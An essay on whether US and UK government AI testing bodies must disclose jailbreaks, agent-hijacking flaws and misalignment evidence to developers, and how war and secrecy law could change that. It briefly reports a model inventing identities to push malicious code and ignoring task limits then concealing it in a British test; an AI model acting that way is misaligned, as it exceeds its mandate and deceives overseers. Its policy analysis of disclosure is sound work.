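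AI companies disagree about this too. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI companies' policies on reporting flaws, counted 14 mentions of prompt injection, the technique behind agent hijacking, and 11 of jailbreaks. Seven companies excluded attacks that result from expected model behaviour. An agency could cite these policies to argue that leaving jailbreaks out was reasonable, though they don't bind a government.

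Evidence of misalignment fits the definition worst. When Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to push malicious code during UK AISI's test in July 2026, no attacker was exploiting the model. The behaviour arguably threatened the integrity of other people's software, which would bring it within the definition. But the review board would have little reason to keep it secret, because a model's tendency to overstep its instructions is hard for a spy to use. A hidden trigger that let an outsider set off bad behaviour, however, would almost certainly meet the definition.

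The British process has no public definition as detailed as this. IPCO's summary refers to "vulnerabilities found in technology", which could easily include a jailbreak and might include misalignment. GCHQ has a lot of freedom to decide whether they count.

### Whether the testing bodies have to submit flaws

The charter covers US government "departments and agencies" and makes no exception for civilian ones. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has a seat on the review board, so the VEP appears to apply to CAISI whenever it finds a qualifying flaw. No public statement confirms this, and there is no public record of CAISI submitting a flaw.

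In practice, CAISI may rarely need to submit flaws for review, because once it tells a developer about a flaw, the flaw counts as publicly known and no longer qualifies. Under a strict reading of the charter, CAISI would have to submit the flaw before telling the developer, and a disputed case could then take 13 business days just to reach the board. OpenAI wrote that CAISI reported the ChatGPT Agent attacks immediately, which suggests that it didn't wait for a review.

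A process meant to favour disclosure could slow down an agency that already discloses everything. It is more useful as a check on an agency that would rather keep flaws secret, such as the NSA. The NSA clearly has to submit qualifying flaws it finds, but if it decided that jailbreaks were misuse of a feature, nobody outside the government would be able to object.

The exemption for partner agreements could also matter, because CAISI has agreements with five frontier developers that provide for sharing results confidentially. It would be odd to cite such an agreement as a reason to withhold a flaw from the model's own developer, since the confidentiality protects that developer. The exemption makes more sense for a flaw that an ally shared and wanted kept secret.

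UK AISI's position is different because it isn't an intelligence agency. GCHQ (2018) described the process as how "the UK intelligence community" handles flaws it discovers. IPCO's 2019 report said analysts "elsewhere within government" may also find flaws, but it defined an equity as a vulnerability known to GCHQ. These descriptions suggest that UK AISI can tell a developer about a jailbreak without asking anyone, and that the process applies only if GCHQ learns of the jailbreak and wants to keep it.

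IPCO has separately worked out which uses of AI fall within its remit. This work covers how public authorities use AI alongside their surveillance powers, but it doesn't settle whether a weakness in a model counts as an equity.

A flaw could also escape review in both countries. Each country exempts flaws shared by the other from its own review, presumably because the country that found the flaw has already reviewed it. But if UK AISI found a jailbreak and shared it with CAISI without putting it through GCHQ's process, American officials could treat it as exempt because it came from a partner. This would do no harm as long as UK AISI had told the developer, which it normally does.

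### The ChatGPT Agent flaws under the American criteria

CAISI told OpenAI about the ChatGPT Agent flaws, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Suppose CAISI had sent them to the VEP instead.

The flaws CAISI found would have qualified for review because they were newly discovered, OpenAI didn't know about them, and they put private information at risk. The misuse exclusion wouldn't have applied, because the attack depended on real security holes as well as hijacking. CAISI would have sent the NSA a description and presumably recommended disclosure. Any agency that wanted to keep the flaws secret would then have had five business days to object.

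If one had objected, officials would have considered the charter's four groups of interests. The table applies them to what OpenAI published about the case.

| Consideration | Facts of the case | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Defence: who is exposed | The product was only weeks old, but people were connecting it to email and other accounts | Disclosure |
| Defence: chance that someone else finds the flaws | The attack took skill and several steps, but CAISI probably found it within about two weeks | Disclosure |
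| Defence: severity | An attacker could take over the systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other sites | Disclosure |
| Defence: ease of repair | OpenAI could fix its own product quickly, and users probably had nothing to install | Disclosure, strongly |
| Intelligence: value | A spy could read a target's accounts without breaking into the target's computer | Retention |
| Intelligence: reliability and alternatives | The attack failed about half the time, few foreign targets would have used the product, and agencies have other ways into an email account | Disclosure |
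| Relations with industry | OpenAI gives CAISI access voluntarily and could withdraw it | Disclosure |
| Relations with other countries | Users in allied countries were exposed, and CAISI works closely with UK AISI | Disclosure |

The case for disclosure is much stronger than the case for secrecy. Ease of repair is probably the most important factor, and it is where AI products differ from the software the charter was written for.

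The argument for keeping the flaws secret would have been stronger if an important foreign target had been using the agent. The board could then have considered a compromise, such as letting an agency use the flaws against that target for a short time. But every other user would have stayed exposed during that time.

A table for a jailbreak would be less one-sided. Disclosure would achieve less because jailbreaks are harder to fix for good, but an agency with a helpful-only model, which isn't trained to refuse harmful requests, would also have less reason to keep one. The risk of damaging the government's relations with the developer would still favour disclosure, perhaps more than any other factor.

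### What researchers have proposed

Before ChatGPT existed, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, asked in *Securing AI* whether governments that know about flaws in machine-learning systems have to disclose them. It noted that decades of argument over ordinary software had produced guidelines on when to disclose, but thought the new kinds of flaw in machine learning justified another look.

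An earlier report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), raised the more radical possibility that people should presume AI systems are vulnerable until someone proves them secure, which would make it unnecessary to disclose new flaws privately. An agency could use this to defend keeping a jailbreak secret, since everyone should already assume that jailbreaks exist. But that assumption doesn't tell a developer which jailbreak to block.

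Normally, the person who finds a software flaw keeps it secret until a patch is ready. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) describes a workshop where participants discussed whether that still makes sense for AI flaws that nobody can fully patch. There was little experience to draw on at the time. The report cites only one known entry about a machine-learning model, as of September 2022, in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of software flaws.

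Later cases suggest that "unpatchable" was too gloomy, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both repaired particular jailbreaks that government testers reported.

The number of jailbreaks makes the choice between disclosing and keeping them less clear. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that one of them had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. If jailbreaks are that common, fixing one secret jailbreak protects the public only a little, and an agency loses little by disclosing it because it can find another. A rule is most needed for rare jailbreaks of well-defended models, where disclosure would protect the public more but the agency would also lose more.

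Disclosure may also have to reach more than one company. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes a proposal for a Disclosure Coordination Center. One reason for the proposal is that a flaw in one AI system often exists in others with similar training data or designs. The VEP is mostly based on the assumption that a flaw belongs to one product with one maker.

These proposals deal mainly with how outside researchers and companies should share flaws. Another proposal, the Stanford working paper *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, recommends applying existing cybersecurity disclosure policies to AI. That would help companies receive reports, but it wouldn't establish when an intelligence agency has to send one.

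The most recent call to change the VEP concerns software flaws that AI finds, not flaws in AI models. In *After the Flood*, Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026) argue that a coming surge in AI-discovered flaws requires changes to how the government retains them for offensive operations. Daniel ran the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. A board of ten agencies can discuss a few dozen flaws a year in detail, but not thousands. If the board also had to review jailbreaks, they might wait a long time for a decision.

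No one appears to have published a full proposal for an equities process designed for flaws in AI models. The CNAS plan for CAISI and the NSA to assess jailbreaks together comes fairly close, but it has no rule for deciding whether to keep a jailbreak secret.

Amending the charter would be simpler than building a new process. An amendment could define jailbreaks and agent hijacking as vulnerabilities, which would stop agencies from using the misuse exclusion. It could also let CAISI tell developers about flaws immediately, so that only an agency wanting to keep a flaw secret would have to ask the board.

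## What war or national-security orders would change

There is no public evidence that UK AISI or CAISI has ever withheld a flaw from a developer so that a government could use it. This is only mildly reassuring, because a government that kept a flaw for spying would also keep that secret, and the developer would have no way to know that a report was missing.

The useful questions are when keeping a flaw secret would be worth the trouble, and whether war or a national-security order would make such cases more common.

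### When keeping a flaw pays

Suppose that during a war a government tester finds a way to hijack an AI agent, much like CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent. Keeping it from the developer makes sense for the government only if all of these are true:

- The tester works for, or passes findings to, an agency that could use the flaw.
- Someone the agency wants to spy on or disrupt is using the flawed model.
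- Nobody else finds the flaw while the agency is using it.
- The developer can't retaliate by cutting off the government's access to its models.

War would affect the testing bodies most directly. UK AISI and CAISI don't run spying operations, so a flaw is mainly useful to them because they can report it. Under a national-security tasking (an order or assignment to do defence or intelligence work), the same staff could pass the flaw to an agency that wants to exploit it.

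War would also give an intelligence agency more targets, but it wouldn't make them use American AI. Enemy officers have good reason to avoid a product that sends their messages to American servers. A more realistic target might be a clerk at a shipping company in a neutral country who lets an American AI agent handle email about the enemy's cargo.

A secret flaw also loses value over time. If outsiders have a 10% chance of finding it each month, the chance that nobody has found it after six months is about 53%. At 30% a month, it is about 12%. These rates are made up, since nobody seems to have published real ones for AI flaws. The real rate is probably higher for a simple jailbreak than for an attack that combines several weaknesses. Using the flaw makes discovery more likely if the product runs on the developer's servers, because each attack gives the developer a chance to notice.

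If a government hides a flaw from the company that developed the model, the company can retaliate, such as by refusing to supply the government with models, and other companies might join it. This threat is developers' main protection, but it works only if the secret comes out and the government can't force the company to keep supplying models.

### Which flaws a government would want to keep

An agent hijack meets these conditions most easily. It could give an intelligence agency access to the accounts of foreign users, including people in countries that are not at war with anyone. The main risk for the agency is losing that access quickly, because the developer may be able to fix the flaw in a day if anyone else reports it.

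A jailbreak of an American model is much less useful to a government that already has helpful-only versions of it. The American military also had a special version of Claude, Claude Gov. Claude Gov's usage policy already permitted offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

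In wartime, officials would want to keep a jailbreak secret mainly to stop it spreading to enemy hackers or terrorists. That is a good reason not to publish it, but a poor one for withholding it from the developer, who can block it for everyone. Models that anyone can download are an exception, because their developers can't repair copies that people already have. Officials might reasonably stay quiet for a while about a jailbreak in one of those models, to avoid advertising it.

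A government at war might hide evidence of misalignment even though such evidence is no use for spying. The United States attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude during the strikes to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Only hours earlier, President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude, but removing it from the Pentagon's systems would have taken months.

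If a tester had found that week that the model sometimes ignored limits on its task and then concealed what it had done, as Claude Mythos 5 later did in a British test, commanders might have classified the finding. They might have wanted to keep Iran from learning how to provoke the behaviour, and to avoid alarming their own troops. Meanwhile, their forces would have kept using the model.

If officials said nothing about a problem, the developer might not find it by itself. According to the court order, Anthropic cannot see the prompts that military users send to Claude Gov. A monitoring tool gives those prompts risk scores, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the tool cannot intervene. Anthropic, the only company able to retrain the model, could therefore be unaware of what the model had done.

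This may be the most likely kind of wartime secrecy, because it only requires an official to decide that a weakness is too sensitive to discuss, not anyone to plan a spying operation. It is also the most self-defeating kind, because it endangers the government's own forces and anyone near their targets.

The case for keeping a flaw secret is much stronger when an adversary's own developer made the model. The adversary's armed forces may well use it, and the developer gives the testers no access that they could lose. In June 2026 the White House told the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies that threaten American security. The published instruction covers analysis and sharing findings with allies. It does not mention exploiting flaws, but an agency that studies a foreign model closely will probably find some.

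### The legal routes to secrecy

Officials who wanted to keep a flaw secret would not need a new law in either country.

Executive Order 13526, signed by President Obama in 2009, sets the basic US rules on classification. An authorised official can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if it belongs to one of several listed categories and its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The categories include intelligence methods, technological matters related to national security, and vulnerabilities of systems related to national security.

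A government tester's report on a jailbreak could fairly easily be classified. A jailbreak that a company's staff found for the company's purposes normally could not, because the government neither produced nor controls that information. Classification would therefore have kept CAISI from reporting the Fable 5 jailbreak if CAISI had found it, but it could not have stopped Amazon's researchers from telling Anthropic.

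The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. This should rule out suppressing evidence of misalignment merely because it would embarrass a commander who chose a bad product. Outsiders would find the rule hard to enforce, since they can't challenge the classification of a document they don't know about. In an emergency, the order also lets agency heads share classified information with people who lack clearances, if this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the country. Classification therefore wouldn't stop senior officials from warning a developer in such an emergency if they wanted to.

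Officials would also normally have to classify a test result if it would reveal a secret testing method. The White House's June memorandum required the Defense Department, the NSA and the director of national intelligence to submit standard methods for testing military and intelligence AI by early October, at "appropriate classification levels", so some of those methods may be secret.

An official can discuss a classified test result with a developer's employee if the employee has a security clearance, needs to know the result, and signs a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting, according to the California court order. A developer with no cleared staff at the start of a war might not get clearances in time to hear about an urgent flaw. The memorandum offers willing companies some help with vetting their personnel.

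Even an engineer with a security clearance may be unable to fix a flaw disclosed in a classified briefing. To train a filter against a jailbreak, the engineer would have to put examples of it into the company's ordinary systems and explain the work to colleagues without clearances. Officials would first have to approve a version that those colleagues could see. A classified briefing can therefore fulfill a promise to tell the developer without getting the public product fixed. It could even slow a repair if the company later found the same flaw itself, because the briefed staff would have to avoid revealing what they already knew.

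The Defense Production Act of 1950 could affect the developer's power to retaliate. It lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise government orders for national defence, and lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used the act in a 2023 order to make developers report the results of their own red-teaming. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that the government might use the act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions the company wanted.

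If the government can compel a developer to supply models, the developer has much less leverage over it. But the act is mainly about supply, and it doesn't plainly allow officials to order a company to leave a known flaw in a public product. Using it to obtain unreleased models for spies to search for flaws would probably lead to a court challenge.

Commerce could also act privately through "is informed" letters, like the one it sent Anthropic in June. But these letters restrict exports, so they would be an awkward way to stop a company from repairing its own software.

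British secrecy law mainly affects the testers. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, civil servants, including UK AISI's staff, commit a crime if they make a damaging disclosure about defence, intelligence or international relations without lawful authority. The staff can lawfully tell OpenAI about a jailbreak because doing so is part of their job, but ministers could narrow the job to exclude such disclosures, using an instruction that the public might never see.

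The rules are stricter for members of the intelligence agencies and for anyone a minister formally notifies that the same duty applies to them. They can commit an offence by revealing anything about security or intelligence work without authority, even if it does no damage. A UK AISI tester who joined a secret wartime project could receive such a notice. The act has no public-interest defence for a tester who then tells the developer without authority.

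Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, GCHQ usually needs a warrant to break into someone's device or account, and both a minister and a senior judge have to approve the warrant. This would restrict the use of an agent hijack, but an agency doesn't need a warrant to keep the hijack secret.

The same act lets ministers give telecommunications companies secret notices that require them to be able to provide access to data. The act defines telecommunications operators broadly, but it is unclear whether the definition includes a company that runs an AI agent. If it does, a minister might try to use a notice to preserve a way into users' accounts. Unlike hiding a flaw, that would involve the developer directly.

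### The secret weapons work of NIST's predecessor

CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has converted to war work before. It was then called the National Bureau of Standards and ordinarily did measurement and testing. In October 1939, more than two years before the United States entered the Second World War, its director took charge of a committee on whether uranium could be used in the likely war effort. By 1941, about 90% of the bureau's staff were doing war work, according to NIST's *Radio Proximity Fuzes*.

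One of the bureau's main projects was a fuze that used reflected radio waves to set off a bomb or rocket near its target, so it didn't need a direct hit. The Army and Navy set the requirements, and the bureau's staff designed and tested the devices. After the war, the staff wrote a complete account of the work, which the government classified as Secret and did not release until 1960.

The military also limited its use of the invention to keep it from the enemy. Invention & Technology's *Deadly Accuracy* describes how forces at first used proximity fuzes only at sea, where an enemy was unlikely to recover one that missed. They did not get approval to fire shells with the fuzes at land targets on the European continent until October 1944. German troops collected fragments soon afterwards but could not piece them together before the war ended.

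An agency that kept a flaw secret would face a similar choice. Using it against a thousand targets would probably reveal it, while using it against a single important target probably would not. The agency would therefore be likely to use the flaw sparingly, which would reduce the government's gain and leave everyone else exposed for longer.

Eight years after the war ended, the bureau, a civilian body, was still doing the secret work it had taken on during the war. Military work came to dominate the bureau, and NIST's official history quotes a committee's finding that basic research began to lose ground "at a tragic rate" after 1950. In 1953 the committee recommended moving the weapons programmes elsewhere. About 2,000 staff then transferred to other agencies, some 1,600 of them from the three divisions that worked on fuzes.

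The precedent shows that a president could put CAISI to work for the military quickly and with little trouble. It is less useful for predicting whether CAISI would keep flaws secret. The fuze was a new invention, so keeping it secret did not leave any American with a dangerous product. A chatbot flaw is already in a product that millions of people use, and keeping it secret leaves those users at risk, which the bureau's managers never had to consider.

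### What the war with Iran changed

The war with Iran is the obvious modern test of whether war leads testing bodies to keep flaws secret. According to Task & Purpose's *Tracking America's latest conflict*, the fighting has had temporary lulls since February 28 but has never fully stopped. At least 21 American service members had died when the outlet published its count in the summer.

Disclosure continued during the war. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported jailbreaks that UK AISI had found in their new models, and in August the institute told OpenAI about the unsanctioned attacks in its tests. However, these examples all involve UK AISI, which answers to a government with its own interests in the war.

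There is less public evidence from the United States for the same months. CAISI was still signing agreements in May and testing Anthropic's safeguards in June, so the war evidently did not end its cooperation with developers. But the clearest public cases of CAISI reporting particular flaws date from 2024 and 2025, so we can't tell whether it reported everything it found in 2026.

American testing became more secretive from June, when the NSA took the central role in classified testing. The official reasons were the hacking abilities of new models and the security of American systems, so the government might well have done the same without the war.

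Iran is also a poor test of whether officials would keep a flaw secret to use it for spying. American sanctions severely limit what American companies can sell there, so few Iranian officials are likely to have connected an American AI agent to their work accounts. An agency that wanted to read their email would normally look for another way to do it. A war against a country whose ministries and businesses relied on American AI would put much more pressure on the testers to keep flaws secret.

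The war had a more visible effect in the courts. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that in April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to intervene in a dispute between Anthropic and the military during an active conflict. If a developer sued in wartime over a flaw the government was hiding, the courts might also decline to intervene, and the flaw could lose its value to the government long before they decided the case.

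### What the Anthropic dispute shows about leverage

That lawsuit is the best available evidence of what happens when a frontier developer refuses a military request. It concerned limits on how the military could use Claude, not the testing bodies or model flaws.

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025 it asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those as well. If it refused, he threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act or formally label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would bar it from military work.

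Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the department applied the label the following week.

Two courts then reached different conclusions under different laws. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On September 25, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel label of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported the majority's view that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so it would not do national-security work. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued in November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because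 it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Evidence in the California case showed that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a copy of Claude once the military has deployed it. Anthropic can't push updates to that copy either, so it has to train a new model to replace it. Cloud companies and the department test each new model themselves before approving it for use.

A developer that discovered the government was keeping a flaw secret could retaliate by withholding its next model, though it could not switch off the models the armed forces already had. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court majority recognised this leverage, writing that the department could not rely on systems "trapped in amber". Frontier models improve so quickly that losing access to new ones could hurt the department within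 months. The threat would be much weaker if rival developers were willing to take the company's place, as Hegseth told Anthropic they were.

The government's behaviour suggests that it did value continued access. The day after Hegseth signed the formal determination, a senior defence official emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April, news reports said the NSA had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model. The June memorandum required agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but allowed them to grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as testing and sharing threat intelligence. Officials evidently wanted to be able to keep testing a company's models even while punishing it.

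Still, Anthropic's punishment might make a developer that suspected the NSA of hiding a flaw hesitate to ask about it. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. One of the complaints against it was that an executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad.

The military also has a good reason to delay publishing the details of a flaw for a time. If a developer fixes the flaw in its public product and describes the repair, an enemy could try the same attack on an older copy inside a military system. That copy may stay vulnerable until the department has tested and installed a new model. The developer still has to know about the flaw, because only the developer can train the replacement.

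### The case for secrecy and the case for disclosure

The wartime argument for keeping a flaw secret is most persuasive when an agency learns that someone planning attacks uses an AI agent, and hijacking that agent is the only way to discover the plans in time to stop them. If the agency told the developer about the flaw, a repair could end its access within a day, and someone at a company with thousands of staff might leak the reason. Keeping the flaw secret for two weeks could save many lives, and the chance that a criminal would find and use it in that time might be quite small.

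Anyone who thinks governments should sometimes spy will find this argument hard to reject completely. But it justifies a short delay in disclosing a flaw for one operation, not a general policy of collecting flaws in case they turn out to be useful, because the chance of someone else finding them keeps rising while the benefit remains hypothetical.

It also depends on the target using the same product as everyone else. In a war, those users may include the people a country most needs to protect. Its soldiers, arms factories and hospitals are likely to adopt AI products from its own companies or an ally's, and an enemy has good reason to look for flaws in them. War increases the harm from leaving those flaws unfixed at least as much as it increases the value of exploiting them.

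Speed is also a reason to disclose flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers need to hear about any jailbreak quickly and fix it urgently. When a fix on the developer's servers can protect every user at once, the harm from each day of not telling the developer is unusually clear.

Secrecy would put future testing at risk too. If one hidden hijack became public, developers might share less with the testers, and the government might lose early warning of many later flaws. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that foreign developers may have security concerns about giving their models to an American signals-intelligence agency, and proof that the agency had kept a flaw secret would confirm those concerns.

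The argument for disclosing flaws in American models is clearly stronger than the argument for secrecy, except perhaps for a brief delay when lives depend on a particular operation. The argument for secrecy is much stronger when an enemy's developer made the model and the enemy's forces use it, because telling the developer might amount to telling the enemy, and the government would lose no cooperation by staying silent. Even then, officials would have to consider civilians and allies who had downloaded the same model.

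### Terms that developers could ask for

Much of this could be settled in writing before a crisis. In June, Ropes & Gray advised developers to examine the terms of early access under Order 14409 before taking part, since the details were still negotiable. The resulting framework may already contain some protections, but it is secret.

There is a more general model to build on. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, contrasted the improvised reporting of AI harms with the established system for software vulnerabilities, and proposed a similar system for AI. A testing agreement could apply the same idea to governments with a few specific terms:

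- Testers tell the developer about a flaw within five business days of confirming it.
- The government uses what it learns in testing only to evaluate and improve models, and not for spying or military operations.
- Only a named senior official can delay a report. The official must give reasons in writing, and the delay ends automatically after 30 days.
- The agreement stays in force during a war or national emergency. If the government suspends any part of it, it tells the developer that it has done so.
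- Testers record everyone outside their own organisation who sees a flaw before the developer has fixed it.

The numbers are only examples, but a deadline is probably the most useful of these terms. Silence past a known date is a breach, and no one has to prove what an official intended. The rule on suspension matters because a developer that knew reporting had stopped could put more effort into its own red-teaming, even without knowing which flaw was involved.

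A ban on operational use would address the motive for secrecy, but an agreement with CAISI would bind only CAISI. If the NSA learned of a flaw through a joint exercise, it could argue that it never accepted the ban. To prevent this, the NSA would have to sign the agreement too, or CAISI would have to promise not to share unfixed flaws with any agency that hadn't signed.

Such terms have limits even when everyone signs, because the 2024 memoranda are not legally binding and a contract can't authorize an official to reveal classified information. The agreement could reduce the second problem by requiring testers to write an unclassified description of each flaw from the start.

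Developers might also worry that asking for a ban would get them punished as Anthropic was. Judge Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that a replacement supplier would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label, as Bot Mutiny reported. A restriction on testers is easier to defend than one on soldiers, because it doesn't stop the military from using the model. The risk would be lower still if several developers asked for the same terms together, or if Congress required them.

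The hardest problem is detecting a breach, because a developer can't complain about a report it doesn't know is missing. The developer could keep encrypted records of government test sessions, and an independent inspector could hold the key. The inspector, who would need a clearance, could compare a sample of the records with the reports the developer had received. In Britain, IPCO already inspects GCHQ's decisions about software flaws and would be a natural choice. The United States has no outside inspector with that job, so Congress would have to give it to someone, such as an inspector general with access to both CAISI and the NSA.
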